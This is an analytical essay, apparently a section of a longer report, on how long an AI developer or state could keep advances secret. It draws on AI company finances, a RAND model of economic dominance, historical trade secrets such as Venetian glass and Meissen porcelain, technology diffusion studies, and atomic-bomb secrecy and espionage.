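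Money was the main reason given against secrecy, and it also came up in ten interviews. A startup founder said that AI companies have to raise another $20 billion every year, and that investors want to see revenue growing. A researcher at a leading company argued, much as Christiano does, that AI companies know much less than their customers about every field except AI, so they gain more by trading than by trying to automate everything themselves. Several interviewees expected companies to compromise by selling weaker versions and keeping the full model. One predicted that a company would never release its largest model but would use it to train the cheaper ones it sells.

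These are the opinions of a small group. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, did not choose them at random, and used an AI model to sort the answers into categories. The interviews are more useful for the reasons people gave than for the percentages. A company can also keep a model internal for a while and release it later. OpenAI spent six months on safety work and further development before it released GPT-4, and during that time only OpenAI and those it chose could use the model.

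### How long could an AI company stop selling?

The sums have grown much larger since Kokotajlo pointed to DeepMind's losses. OpenAI spent $19.18 billion on research and development in 2025, more than its revenue of $13.07 billion, according to Jacobs's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it*. In the third quarter of 2026, it had revenue of $10 billion and an operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). That quarterly loss was about eleven times what DeepMind had been losing in a year.

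Investors have covered these losses so far, which supports Kokotajlo's view. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026, and The Decoder's *OpenAI tripled revenue to $5.7 billion in Q1* (2026) put its cash and securities at more than $73 billion. But they were funding a company whose sales were growing very fast. CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026) reports that OpenAI was on track to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026 and another $40 billion in 2027, when it expected revenue of $105 billion.

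These figures allow a crude estimate of how long OpenAI could last without sales if it kept its discoveries to itself. If it raised no more money, its $73 billion would fall to about $32 billion by the end of 2026. Its plans for 2027 imply spending roughly $145 billion, which is its expected revenue plus the cash it would use on top. At that rate, $32 billion would last less than three months without sales. If OpenAI also stopped running its models for customers, the savings would stretch this to almost five months, assuming the profit margin of early 2026. But it would then have to give up the chips that had served customers, which its researchers would presumably want.

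It is uncertain how much computing a silent company would need. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI faces a make-or-break year in 2026* describes OpenAI's computing needs as closely tied to its revenue. Those needs grew from 200 megawatts in 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts in 2025, while revenue rose from just over $1 billion to a reported $13 billion. A company without customers could manage with less, but the cost of training new models was also rising.

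Anthropic comes much closer to covering its costs. It made an operating profit of nearly $1 billion in the second quarter of 2026. In the third quarter it lost $567 million on revenue of about $17 billion, and Asianet Newsable attributes much of that loss to $5 billion of computing capacity bought on expensive short-term contracts. About $94 billion of its $104 billion net loss for the first nine months was an accounting charge that arose because the company had become more valuable.

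Anthropic's commitments would still make it hard to stop selling. Its November filing lists $900.9 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027. The company expected to receive $84.6 billion from its planned share offering and a private sale of shares to business partners. That would more than cover the year's commitments, so a leader that had completed a successful share sale could perhaps stay silent for a year, compared with the roughly five years Kokotajlo had imagined.

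Anthropic could not easily cut itself off from its competitors either. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell it computing power, resell Claude and offer their own AI, and Amazon and Google have also invested in it. Anthropic thus depends on the rest of the economy in the way Christiano described, except that some of its suppliers are also its rivals.

Investors can change their minds quickly, too. In October 2026, some cut their valuations of Anthropic from roughly $2 trillion to about $1.5 trillion within a week, after the company disclosed some financial details, according to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026). They might be more patient with a company that could show AI improving itself. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, cited progress on self-improving AI when he said "there might be good reasons to be a private company". An AI laboratory inside a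 large, profitable company has more freedom because its parent can fund it from other sales.

### States and reinvestment

A government can fund a secret project for longer than any investor can, because it can tax. Kokotajlo suggested that a state could let a booming private AI industry sell its products, tax the whole economy, and spend the money on a project that keeps all its discoveries secret. The project's budget would grow with the economy, so the project would not fall behind the companies that sell. This answers most of Christiano's objection, which was about single companies and small projects. He already accepted that a major power could pull ahead, and expected this to take less time as progress accelerated.

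Sytsma (2026) modelled this larger contest for RAND in *Decisive Economic Advantage*. Two blocs compete, and the leader starts with better AI, wider use of it across its economy, and more hardware to run it. These leads tend to fade as the follower imitates and invests. But they also reinforce one another, because better AI spreads through the economy faster, developers learn from its wide use how to improve it, and the extra income buys more hardware.

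When hardware is scarce and investment responds quickly, the gap widens if

*km* > *a*(*b* − *m*)

Here *a* and *b* are the yearly rates at which the leads in technology and hardware fade, *m* is how strongly extra income turns into hardware, and *k* is how strongly use improves the technology. Suppose both leads fade at a rate of 0.2 a year. If *m* is 0.05, the gap widens only if *k* is above 0.6. If *m* is 0.1, which Sytsma likens to wartime mobilisation, *k* only has to be above 0.2. Nobody knows what *k* is, so Sytsma tried values from 0 to 1.

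He ran the model 4,000 times with different numbers, each time for 20 simulated years. In about a fifth of the runs, the blocs converged. In about half, the leader's income reached a hundred times the follower's. A longer head start made this hundredfold gap more common but hardly changed how often the blocs converged, which depended on the feedbacks.

The shares depend on the ranges Sytsma chose, so they are not odds. In 1,942 of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, he had assumed that a lead in AI technology reinforces itself, as it might if AI did the research. He drew the parameter for this uniformly from a range, five eighths of which implied self-reinforcement, so roughly 1,500 runs lacked it. Only 82 of those, between 5% and 6%, reached a hundredfold gap, and reinvestment in hardware drove 80 of the 82. In this model, reinvestment can make a lead grow without self-improving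 AI, but it seldom produces overwhelming dominance within 20 years.

Such a lead is also easier to stop. Sytsma tested a package of measures, including tight controls on advanced chips, that the follower adopts once the leader's income is five times its own. At medium strength, the package prevented a hundredfold gap in 67.5% of the cases without self-reinforcing technology, but in only 6.2% of those with it. He does not claim that any lead is permanent, because conditions can change.

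The model assumes that AI can replace human workers in every task, that it does what its operators intend, and that the strength of each feedback stays constant. It also leaves out most trade between the blocs. Sytsma notes that if followers caught up faster as the gap grew, the gap would level off at a very large size instead of widening forever.

In Sytsma's model, a state that wants to keep its discoveries from a rival must still let its own economy use the technology, because the income and much of the learning come from use, but it does not have to sell anything abroad. Wide use brings more people into contact with the technology, and some of them may carry what they learn across the border. In the model, technology spreads to the follower at the same rate however widely the leader uses it, so the model probably understates how hard it would be to keep a lead.

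## How long did guilds and states keep technologies secret?

Governments have long tried to stop skilled workers from taking valuable techniques abroad. Venice guarded its glassmaking, Saxony its porcelain and Britain its textile machines. In each case the secret spread mainly through people who moved. Some secrets lasted much longer than others, and Venice kept its lead in glassmaking even after its secret got out.

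### Venetian glass

In the first half of the fifteenth century, glassmakers on Murano, an island in the Venetian lagoon, developed a crystal glass clearer than any made before. The historian Francesca Trivellato describes their methods in a chapter of Epstein and Prak's *Guilds, Innovation, and the European Economy, 1400-1800* (2008). The glassmakers bought the ashes of seashore plants, the best of which came from Syria and Egypt, and refined them into nearly pure sodium carbonate, which helps silica melt. They made the silica by grinding quartz pebbles from the rivers Ticino and Adige. The work also took great skill.

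The Venetian state severely punished people who took glassmaking skills or raw materials abroad. Hyperallergic's *Discovering the Secrets of Venetian Glass*, citing the Corning Museum of Glass, reports that glassmakers who tried to leave once risked a stiff fine and four years rowing a galley, and that in another period anyone could kill them without punishment. Courtauld's *From Venice to London* describes confining the industry to Murano as part of the same policy. But Trivellato attributes the 1291 order that moved the kilns there to the government's fear of fires in the city.

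The rules often failed. By the sixteenth century, Italian glassmakers had settled in new centres across Europe, starting with Antwerp. The Museo Correr in Venice lists France, England, Denmark and Persia among their later destinations. Workers also moved the other way, and Scuro's *Shaping Identity through Glass in Renaissance Venice* uses this two-way movement to re-examine how secretive the trade was. In 1612 Antonio Neri, a Florentine priest, published the first printed manual of glassmaking. In 1665 and 1666 Jean-Baptiste Colbert, Louis XIV's finance minister, attracted some Murano glassworkers to Paris to set up a royal mirror factory.

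Secrets spread faster within Murano, where all the furnaces stood along one street. Most of the island's producers learned to make the new crystal within a few decades. Recipe books were valuable enough to be part of a dowry, and rivals sometimes stole them.

Venice remained Europe's leading glassmaker until the late seventeenth century, long after its workers had begun to settle abroad. It lost the lead to foreign inventions. In 1676 an English inventor patented a lead crystal, and in the same year Johann Kunckel made a crystal in Bohemia with potash. Both could match Venetian glass and used much cheaper materials. A French patent of 1688 covered a way of casting mirrors by pouring melted glass onto a large surface. The method produced much bigger plates in half the time, and unskilled workers could do much of the work. The English and Bohemian inventions apparently owed a lot to Venetian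 emigrants and to Neri's manual. The leaks therefore harmed Venice more by giving its rivals something to improve on than by letting them copy its glass.

Venice then became a follower itself. The recipe book of Ettore Bigaglia (d. 1694), one of Murano's largest producers, includes an English-type crystal. But Murano did not adopt the French method of making mirrors until the mid-nineteenth century. The method was no secret by then, but it required far more capital than Venetian producers were used to investing, and the master glassblowers had obtained a ban on foreign mirrors. The industry turned to small mirrors and glass beads instead, and by the late eighteenth century it was producing about twice as much as it had two centuries earlier.

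Knowledge that left Venice did not become public immediately, because emigrants had their own reasons to keep it secret. According to the Economic History Society's *Adapting Glassmaking Knowledge and Labour Structures in Early Modern Britain*, immigrant glassmakers in Britain kept their most important techniques within their families and refused to teach outsiders. Members of one such family, the Hennezells, were working in Newcastle in 1619 and in Glasgow in 1776. On each recorded occasion, a glassworks had hired them to introduce a new product or rescue a struggling business.

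### Meissen porcelain

Chinese potters had made hard white porcelain for about a thousand years before anyone in Europe did. Europeans could buy it but could not work out from the finished cups and plates how to make their own. Johann Friedrich Böttger, an alchemist, was the first to succeed. Augustus the Strong, ruler of Saxony and king of Poland, had locked him up in the hope that he would make gold. The crucial ingredient was kaolin, a white clay. The Meissen factory's own history dates the first successful firing to 15 January 1708, while American Scientist's *Meissen Chymistry* puts Böttger's first true white porcelain in 1709.

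Augustus founded the factory in January 1710 and housed it in the Albrechtsburg, a castle at Meissen, where it stayed for nearly 150 years. The factory strictly guarded its recipe, known as the Arcanum. By 1713 the business was an economic success, which gave other rulers and entrepreneurs a good reason to want the recipe.

Saxony's European monopoly on hard porcelain lasted about eleven years. In 1717 Claudius Innocentius du Paquier, an official of the imperial war council in Vienna, decided to open a porcelain factory. According to the Frick Collection, a museum in New York, he used his diplomatic connections to recruit a painter, an expert in building kilns, and the kiln master Samuel Stöltzel from Meissen. Stöltzel had worked closely with Böttger since 1705 and brought the recipe for the porcelain paste with him. In May 1718 the emperor gave du Paquier the exclusive right to make porcelain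 in Vienna for 25 years. According to the Metropolitan Museum of Art's *German and Austrian Porcelain in the Eighteenth Century*, the new factory could make hard porcelain by about 1719, and its material was quite similar to Meissen's.

Whether Vienna used the stolen recipe is disputed. Sturm-Bednarczyk and O'Donovan (2005) state in *The Early Viennese Porcelain of Claudius Innocentius du Paquier* that the Viennese paste was a different chemical compound. Even so, with Meissen's former kiln master, Stöltzel, the Vienna factory managed in about two years what other Europeans had failed to do for generations. His experience of firing porcelain probably helped a good deal, whichever recipe the factory used.

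### Britain's machines and artisans

Britain had a harder task than Saxony because it tried to guard the skills of whole industries. A law of 1719 forbade craftsmen to emigrate to France or any other rival country and penalised anyone who tried to entice them away. An artisan who ignored an official warning to come home could lose his property in Britain and his rights as a subject. According to a book extract from Grove Atlantic, officials at first worried mainly about iron founders and watchmakers. There were few reliable textbooks or journals, so the best way to steal an innovation was to bribe a skilled workman to leave his employer.

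The French government worked systematically to acquire English technology. ERIH's *On Early Technology Transfer* describes John Holker, a Catholic born near Manchester who supported the exiled Stuart kings. For several decades he collected details of English methods for the French authorities, obtained samples of tools and products, and persuaded experienced workmen to move to France. Parliament responded with more laws, which banned the export of essential tools and machines and further restricted skilled workers' travel. Textile machinery became the main concern after the middle of the century. In *Industrial Espionage and Technology Transfer*, the historian John Harris found that France went on acquiring British workers, machines and production methods despite the law.

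The most famous emigrant, Samuel Slater, had served an apprenticeship in a Derbyshire cotton mill that used Richard Arkwright's water-powered spinning machines. In 1789 he sailed for the United States, where societies had been promoting manufacturing and encouraging skilled immigrants since the 1780s. He told no one what he did for a living before he left. In Rhode Island the merchant Moses Brown already had some machines modelled on Arkwright's, but could not get them to work properly. Slater built new ones from memory, and they were spinning cotton by the end of 1790. Arkwright had patented his machine in 1769, so the United States was about 21 years behind. Germany had a mill of Arkwright's type by about 1784, at Ratingen, near Düsseldorf.

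Brown's useless machines show why Britain worried about people as well as equipment. According to *Expatriate British Engineers in the Industrial Revolution* (Grace's Guide), foreigners who bought British machinery or learned about its design often made little progress until experienced engineers and workers came to help. A competent carpenter could make a spinning jenny, an early hand-powered machine, but most later inventions were much harder to build.

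Stopping either people or machines from leaving proved very difficult. Jeremy (1977), in *Damming the Flood*, traced the bans from 1780 to 1843 through the records of the Board of Trade, which coordinated much of the effort. He found that the bans became more and more contradictory and impossible to enforce, despite the officials' ingenuity. *Export Controls During the Industrial Revolution*, a blog post about his article, mentions that smugglers loaded heavy machinery at major ports and could even buy insurance for it.

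Many British industrialists opposed the bans too. They wanted foreign customers and feared that the bans would make other countries try harder to develop their own industries. Parliament let artisans emigrate freely from 1824 but kept some restrictions on exporting machinery until 1843. During those 19 years, a British mechanic could legally go abroad and build machines that his former employer might not be allowed to export.

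It is hard to tell how much the bans delayed Britain's rivals. Another study, Jeremy's *British Textile Technology Transmission to the United States*, looked at how businessmen around Philadelphia acquired the new technology between 1770 and 1820. It found that the technology's arrival depended on markets and technical constraints as well as on efforts to help or hinder the transfer. Some of the 21 years before Slater's mill may therefore have had nothing to do with secrecy, especially since revolution and war with Britain filled much of that time.

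### The Chamberlens' forceps

The Chamberlen family in England kept the obstetric forceps secret for longer than Saxony kept its own secret, without a castle or a law to protect it. The Chamberlens were Huguenots, or French Protestants, who had settled in England in 1569, according to Case Western Reserve University's *Secrets! The curious history of the Chamberlen forceps*. One of them invented the forceps, a two-bladed instrument for gripping a baby's head in a difficult birth, in the first half of the seventeenth century. The family carried the instrument to births in an ornate box so that nobody would see it, according to the University of Houston's radio series The Engines of Our Ingenuity.

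The Chamberlens did try to sell the secret. Phillips's *Men-Midwives of the past* describes how Hugh Chamberlen went to Paris in 1670 and offered to deliver a patient of François Mauriceau, the leading obstetrician, who was treating a very small woman with rickets. Chamberlen failed and ruptured her uterus, which killed her, and he quickly left France. In the 1680s the family sought a patent and tried to sell the secret to other English practitioners, without success. Hugh later seems to have sold the instrument to doctors in the Netherlands. Such a simple device is hard to sell because buyers want to see it before they pay, and once they have seen it they can have it copied.

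Obstetrical forceps were kept secret for about a hundred years and became generally known only in the first half of the eighteenth century. In *The Obstetrical Forceps*, an 1878 lecture, White credits two English practitioners, Chapman and Giffard, with making them known. Chapman published the first account of the instrument in the 1730s.

How long a secret lasted probably depended most on how many people knew it. If each person who knows a secret has a 1% chance of giving it away each year, four people can expect to keep it for about 25 years, and a hundred people for about one. The Chamberlens needed to trust only a few relatives, who all profited from staying silent, whereas Meissen depended on employees whom a rival could hire.

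The Chamberlen family also sold deliveries rather than forceps, so customers had nothing to take home and examine. Its rivals were slow to develop a better method of their own. In difficult births they commonly fastened hooks in the child's head, a practice that Hugh Chamberlen criticised in 1672 in the preface to his translation of Mauriceau's textbook.

### Comparing the lags

| Technology | In use from | Known to a rival by | Approximate lag |
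|---|---|---|---|
| Venetian crystal glass | Early to mid 1400s | 1500s | A century |
| Meissen porcelain | 1708 | 1719 (Vienna) | 11 years |
| Arkwright's spinning machine | 1769 | 1784 (Germany), 1790 (United States) | 15 to 21 years |
| Obstetric forceps | Early 1600s | 1730s | A century |

The dates for glass and forceps are rough. Emigrants may have taken the crystal recipe abroad earlier than the surviving evidence suggests, and the Dutch doctors had some version of the Chamberlens' instrument before 1730. If secrets typically lasted between 11 and 100 years, the leak rate would be between about 0.1% and 0.8% a month, far below the one sixth a month in the leak model's example. But four cases are too few to establish an average, and historians did not pick them at random.

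Venice doesn't fit the calculation based on how many people held a secret. Murano had 162 master glassblowers in 1674. If each had a 1% chance of giving the secret away in any year, about one or two would have done so annually, and quite possibly they did. But a master who left could not take the whole industry with him, because a foreign glasshouse also needed suitable ashes and silica, a good furnace, and workers with other skills. By contrast, a single look at the forceps could reveal nearly everything that mattered.

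Kokotajlo has claimed that whole economies leak more than single projects. The Chamberlens kept their secret for a long time, which fits this claim, but Meissen was also a single project, and it kept its secret for less time than Britain kept Arkwright's machine. The size of the group may matter less than whether outsiders know it has something worth stealing and can hire its members.

### Secrets that left no record

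Historians can study a secret only if somebody left evidence of it. A technique that never leaked and died with its owners may have left none, so a list of famous secrets tends to contain those that got out. This makes secrecy look less effective than it was. Greek fire, a weapon that Byzantine ships used to set fire to enemy fleets, is an unusual exception. Chroniclers described its effects, so people know that it existed, but nobody is sure what was in it.

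For many years people believed, but could not prove, that the Chamberlen family had invented the forceps. Then in 1813 someone found a hidden store of instruments, including early forceps, in the family's former house in Essex. Gooch reports in *A Practical Compendium of Midwifery* that the find also contained a petition to the House of Commons, in which the family hinted that it would disclose its method for a sum of money. If the next owner of the house had thrown everything away, historians would know much less about what the Chamberlens had and how they tried to sell it.

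Histories of guarded technologies also seldom mention secrets that leaked within weeks, because few people ever thought of them as secrets. This creates the opposite bias, making secrecy look more effective than it was. The famous cases therefore probably leave out both the shortest-lived and the longest-lived secrets, and nobody knows which omission matters more.

Some kinds of knowledge also leave better records than others. Between 1474 and 1788 the Venetian Senate granted at least 1,904 patents, but Trivellato points out that glassmaking patents mostly describe instruments and machines and contain little about chemical processes. The best evidence for chemical processes comes from private recipe books, and about seventy of the surviving books remain unpublished in private collections. Government files are incomplete too, because the Board of Trade could record only the smugglers it heard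 about.

### Did diffusion speed up along with technology?

Economists have tried to make up for the shortage of cases by measuring how long countries took to adopt new technologies. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2008) covers 15 technologies, including steamships, railways, telephones, cars and personal computers, in 166 countries from 1820 to 2003. On average, countries adopted a technology 47 years after its invention, and the median was 35 years. The journal version (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) puts the average at 45 years.

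They estimated when each country first used each technology from how quickly growth in its use was slowing, rather than looking the date up. In their model, use grows fastest soon after adoption and then settles into a steadier trend. For steam and motor ships, which they date to a 1788 patent, this method gives adoption in 1813 for the United States, 1868 for Argentina, 1901 for Japan and 1959 for Nigeria. They had enough data for 1,278 country-technology pairs. About a third of these gave implausible or imprecise dates, such as adoption long before the invention, so the averages come from the remaining 836.

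Newer technologies spread faster. For each decade later that a technology was invented, the average delay before a country adopted it was 4.3 years shorter. Steamships and railways took about a century to reach half of the countries in the sample, while personal computers and the internet took less than 15 years. The trend was almost the same before and after 1950, so it began long before digital technology. The earlier *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* (Comin, Hobijn and Rovito) found that countries' levels of use converged three times faster for technologies developed since 1925 than for older ones.

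Fink, Menéndez and Raffo extended the work to 31 technologies in 139 countries in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a working paper for the World Intellectual Property Organization. The average lag was 41 years. It fell from almost 120 years for ships and for the spindles used in spinning to two years for 4G mobile networks. But some recent inventions were slow to spread. Solar power took 56 years on average, counting from the first silicon solar cell in 1954.

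The data exaggerate the recent acceleration. 4G arrived in 2009 and the figures end in 2023, so no country could have adopted it more than 14 years late, and countries still without it are left out. Similarly, Comin and Hobijn date personal computers to 1973 and include a country only if it has more than ten years of data by 2003, which rules out lags much above 20 years. The older technologies give better evidence, because slow countries had time to appear in the figures. For cars and trucks, which date from 1885, the average lag was about 39 years, a third of the lag for ships and spindles.

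Adoption lags are still a poor guide to how long secrets last. Most of these technologies were sold openly, and countries went without them for other reasons. Cars, for example, need roads and petrol stations, and many people couldn't afford one. The lag is then much longer than the secret lasted. It can also be much shorter, because a country can adopt mobile phones without learning how to make them, just as Europeans used Chinese porcelain long before Böttger. The averages also include many poor countries that couldn't compete with the inventor. A leader cares about its nearest rival, which may catch up decades before the average country.

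With those reservations, we can use the older figures to compare roughly how fast technologies spread with how fast technology progressed. Income per person in the leading economies grew by a little over 1% a year in the early nineteenth century and by about 2% in the twentieth, which suggests that technological progress became roughly twice as fast. Adoption lags were a third as long for inventions of the 1880s as for those of the 1780s. Diffusion therefore seems to have kept up with progress, but this happened over about a century, during which countries built railways, telegraph lines and schools.

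## What did secrecy and spying change in the race for the atomic bomb?

The atomic bomb reached a second country much sooner than steamships or cars usually did. The United States tested the first one in July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own on 29 August 1949. American officials guarded the work closely, but sketches of the design began to reach Moscow shortly before the American test. Kokotajlo cited the four years between the tests to argue that theft might not help a follower quickly.

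### Physicists who stopped publishing

Physicists began keeping nuclear secrets before their governments asked them to. In December 1938 European scientists discovered fission, the splitting of uranium nuclei by neutrons. If each split released enough neutrons to split more nuclei, a chain reaction might follow, and perhaps an explosion. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* describes how Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, tried to keep such research from Nazi Germany. Under his plan, physicists would still send papers to journals to establish who had made each discovery, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts privately.

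By early April 1939, groups in New York and Washington had agreed to delay publishing, and two leading British physicists supported the plan. Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris refused. Its members doubted that every laboratory would keep to the agreement, and feared losing credit and funding to those that didn't. Szilard had argued that the Americans should stay silent whatever the French did, because the Americans could then read Joliot's results while he couldn't read theirs. But Szilard's colleagues gave up and published. On 22 April the French group published an estimate of how many neutrons each fission released, and physicists in Britain and Germany soon alerted their governments.

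The war made physicists more willing to keep results secret. In 1940 Enrico Fermi and Herbert Anderson, at Columbia University, found that carbon absorbs so few neutrons that it could be used to slow them down in a nuclear reactor. Fermi thought it absurd to withhold the figure, but a senior colleague persuaded him to. German scientists later measured the same property, wrongly concluded that carbon absorbed too many neutrons, and turned to a rare form of hydrogen, which they never got enough of. Soviet scientists also neglected carbon at first. Weart suggests that publishing the figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. That may be too strong, since Germany decided in about 1941 not to attempt a project on the American scale.

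Some important results still got out. In June 1940 two physicists at Berkeley, who did not see the connection with fission, published a letter describing the first step towards making plutonium, an artificial element that can fuel a bomb. The letter drew protests from as far away as Britain. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, was already asking journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee before printing them. Within weeks the committee controlled all American publication on the subject, without government involvement.

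### What the silence gave away

In 1940, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov helped discover that uranium nuclei sometimes split without being hit by a neutron. According to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, he was a Red Army lieutenant two years later when he came across some recent foreign journals and noticed that they no longer published articles on nuclear topics. He concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on a weapon, and wrote to Stalin recommending that the Soviet Union build one too.

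Flerov was right, but his letter was not the Kremlin's only source of information. *Bomb geographies* (Högselius and Klüppelberg) says that Soviet intelligence learned of the British and American efforts shortly after the German invasion of June 1941, and that these reports turned the leadership's attention to a bomb. The Wilson Center credits both scientists and spies with prompting the small programme that Stalin began in late 1942 or early 1943. Soviet scientists had also raised the possibility before the journals could have given them any such clue. In February 1941, one of them urged the military use of atomic energy on the basis of research published mostly abroad (Maslov 1941, *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People's Commissar of Defence of USSR*).

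The censorship therefore came too late to hide the idea of a bomb, though it did hide the figure for carbon. It also gave Flerov a reason to think that someone was building a bomb. An AI company that suddenly stops publishing might give rivals a similar hint, though a weaker one when most companies already withhold their best work.

### Compartments and spies

The Manhattan Project, which built the American bomb, relied heavily on compartmentalisation, or letting people see only the part of the work they needed. Henry DeWolf Smyth, a Princeton physicist, advised several research groups whose security rules forbade them to communicate with each other. Princeton Alumni Weekly's *How the First Historian of the A-Bomb Achieved a Misinformation Coup* quotes his joke about "not being legally allowed to talk to myself".

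Security officers at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, listened to telephone calls and read the mail. According to *Why spy?* (Wellerstein, 2015), they caught no spies there. The essay *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* gives several reasons for this failure. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, worried a good deal about Congress discovering how much it cost. The FBI and army intelligence shared the job of catching spies and disliked each other. The project also needed the best physicists it could find, and many of them sympathised with the Soviet Union, which was then an ally.

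Fewer than one in a thousand of the project's employees spied for the Soviet Union, but some of the spies knew a great deal. Klaus Fuchs, a German communist who had fled to Britain, worked on the core of the plutonium bomb and on the initiator, the part that releases neutrons to start the chain reaction. Dividing up the work could limit what a factory worker gave away, but some people, including Fuchs, had to know how the parts fitted together.

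He gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the bomb and reported on methods of separating uranium and on how much bomb material the Americans were producing. Theodore Hall, who was 19 when he offered his services, also sent information on uranium separation. Russell McNutt supplied designs of the plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, which produced uranium for the bomb. Alan Nunn May passed on data about a Canadian reactor and a tiny sample of uranium. David Greenglass provided part of a triggering mechanism. *Notes on Dark Sun* quotes a Soviet physicist who joined the intelligence service's atomic department after the war and found about 10,000 pages of reports in its safes.

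A spy like Fuchs has more to report when his laboratory makes discoveries faster. This supports the leak model's assumption that rivals obtain a share of the leader's secrets each month rather than a fixed number. The Soviet Union was limited less by what its spies could collect than by what its scientists could check and use.

### The Smyth Report

In August 1945, days after bombing Nagasaki, the American government published Smyth's history of the bomb project. Officials thought a democratic public should know about such an important weapon, and that the Soviet Union would easily learn most of the contents anyway. They also wanted to show the project's tens of thousands of former employees what they could talk about. Von Hippel stresses in *Smyth's Report Drew Secrecy Lines and Was Not Misinformation* that the report was meant to include only what was safe to release.

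The Smyth Report revealed the size of the American effort and the two materials that worked, uranium-235 and plutonium. It gave much less detail about how to build the plutonium bomb. Soviet officials had it translated quickly, and the translators noticed small differences between its two American editions. The historian Michael Gordin describes how Soviet engineers used it as a general guide to separating uranium, a checklist of problems to solve, and a textbook for thousands of new workers.

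Groves had approved its release because he thought only the fine technical details were worth keeping secret. His opponents in government thought even an outline would save a rival time by showing which methods were worth trying. Gordin, whom *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* quotes, considers these critics "more right than wrong".

Many scientists took a third view: the only real secret was that a bomb could work, and the United States had revealed that at Hiroshima. They agreed with Groves's opponents that general knowledge mattered most, but concluded that further secrecy was pointless. Groves's supporters could reply, as Wellerstein explains, that secrecy did not have to stop a rival forever to be useful, since it would force the rival to spend money and time rediscovering hundreds of industrial tricks.

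Stalin's behaviour partly supports the scientists. His government had known about the American project for years, yet in September 1944 Igor Kurchatov, the Soviet programme's scientific director, was still pleading for more support. Stalin ordered an all-out effort only in August 1945, after the explosions convinced him, as years of intelligence reports had not, that a bomb was possible. His engineers still had to learn how to make one, and for that they used both the Smyth Report and stolen details that it left out.

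### What the Soviet Union did with the design

The American plutonium bomb worked by implosion. Explosives around a ball of plutonium squeezed it until it was dense enough for a chain reaction. Yuli Khariton, who led the design of the Soviet bomb, was already working on a different bomb with his colleagues, but after Hiroshima the project's leaders decided to copy the American one because they knew it would work. Peter Kapitsa, a leading Soviet physicist, objected that the American way was slow and expensive. The scientists had strong reason to prefer a safe choice, because they feared for their lives if the first test failed.

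In an interview reported in Higgins's *Cambridge man who led the Russian race for the bomb*, Khariton said the Soviet physicists repeated all the American calculations in case the material was disinformation. A trick was also less likely because two spies had sent the implosion design. Only Khariton and a few trusted colleagues saw Fuchs's papers, so they could compare their staff's results with answers the staff had not seen. Lavrenti Beria, the secret police chief in charge of the project, knew no physics and couldn't judge the work himself, but he could ask whether it matched a bomb that had already exploded.

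Most of the work in making a nuclear weapon is producing material such as plutonium, which documents could not supply. The Soviet Union needed mines, reactors, processing plants and trained workers to produce it. The Americans had employed up to 45,000 people just to build the plutonium reactors at Hanford, in Washington State. Even after its first test, the Soviet Union was so short of plutonium that it may have had no bombs for two years.

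Britain and the United States had also bought up much of the world's good uranium ore. The Soviet Union could make plutonium in reactors with its poorer ore, but separating enough uranium-235 for a simpler bomb would have been slower and more expensive. The stolen design for a plutonium bomb therefore made the shortage of good ore less of an obstacle.

### How much time did the spies save?

Khariton thought that the stolen plans brought the first Soviet explosion forward by two or three years. The historian David Holloway similarly judged that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without them. He pointed to its strong physicists and radiochemists, its competent engineers, and the progress its scientists had made on chain reactions before the German invasion. In 1951 the Soviet Union tested a bomb of its own design, which was smaller and twice as powerful as the first bomb,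 which was copied from the stolen plans. The timing fits Holloway's estimate, but by then the designers had the factories and experience from building the first one.

Gordin is not sure that the spies saved any time, because Soviet scientists spent so much effort checking the spies' information. He accepts that the spies "surely saved much uncertainty". Wellerstein also thinks the time saved is hard to measure because of this checking.

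But checking a design is usually easier than inventing one, and the stolen plans also helped the Soviet team avoid dead ends. The Americans had at first planned to fire one piece of plutonium into another, as in a gun. In the spring of 1944 they discovered that the plutonium from their reactors would start its chain reaction too soon, and in July they abandoned the plan. Los Alamos then had to concentrate on implosion, whereas Khariton's team could start with it. A saving of two or three years therefore seems plausible, though nobody can calculate it precisely.

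Groves had expected a much longer lead. According to Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?*, he said in 1945 that a great power with "no particular ideas" would need 5 to 20 years, depending on how hard it tried and how much it neglected security. A month later he told the Senate that the Soviet Union would need 15 to 20 years if it worked in complete secrecy. He had a low opinion of Soviet industry and scientists, and he did not know how many ideas the Soviets already had.

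*Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* argues that Stalin, who had refused in 1948 to support a North Korean invasion of the South, agreed in 1950 partly because he expected the Soviet bomb to deter the Americans. If so, a delay of two or three years in the Soviet bomb might have postponed the Korean War or even prevented it.

### Can documents teach someone to build a bomb?

The sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argued that designing a bomb takes tacit knowledge as well as documents. They claimed that if every designer retired without training a successor, nuclear weapons would to some extent be "uninvented", and a later generation would have to do much of the inventing again.

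Part of their evidence is that experts badly underestimated the original task. MacKenzie reports in *Knowing Machines* that the first plan for Los Alamos provided for 38 scientists and assistants and five secretaries. Less than three years later, the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000. The physics was mostly clear by 1943, but the staff had to learn how to shape plutonium, cast explosives without bubbles, and set off many detonators almost simultaneously.

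The countries that copied the bomb had similar trouble. When Khariton asked for 70 people, Soviet officials wondered why he needed so many, but he ended up needing many times that number. Britain had sent more than twenty scientists to Los Alamos, and after the war they wrote a manual from memory. But none of them knew how to make a crucible that molten plutonium would not corrode. Their explosive castings shrank unevenly, so they filled the gaps with adhesive tape. Decades later, American officials said that China had given Pakistan a tested design, but that Pakistan still took several years to master implosion.

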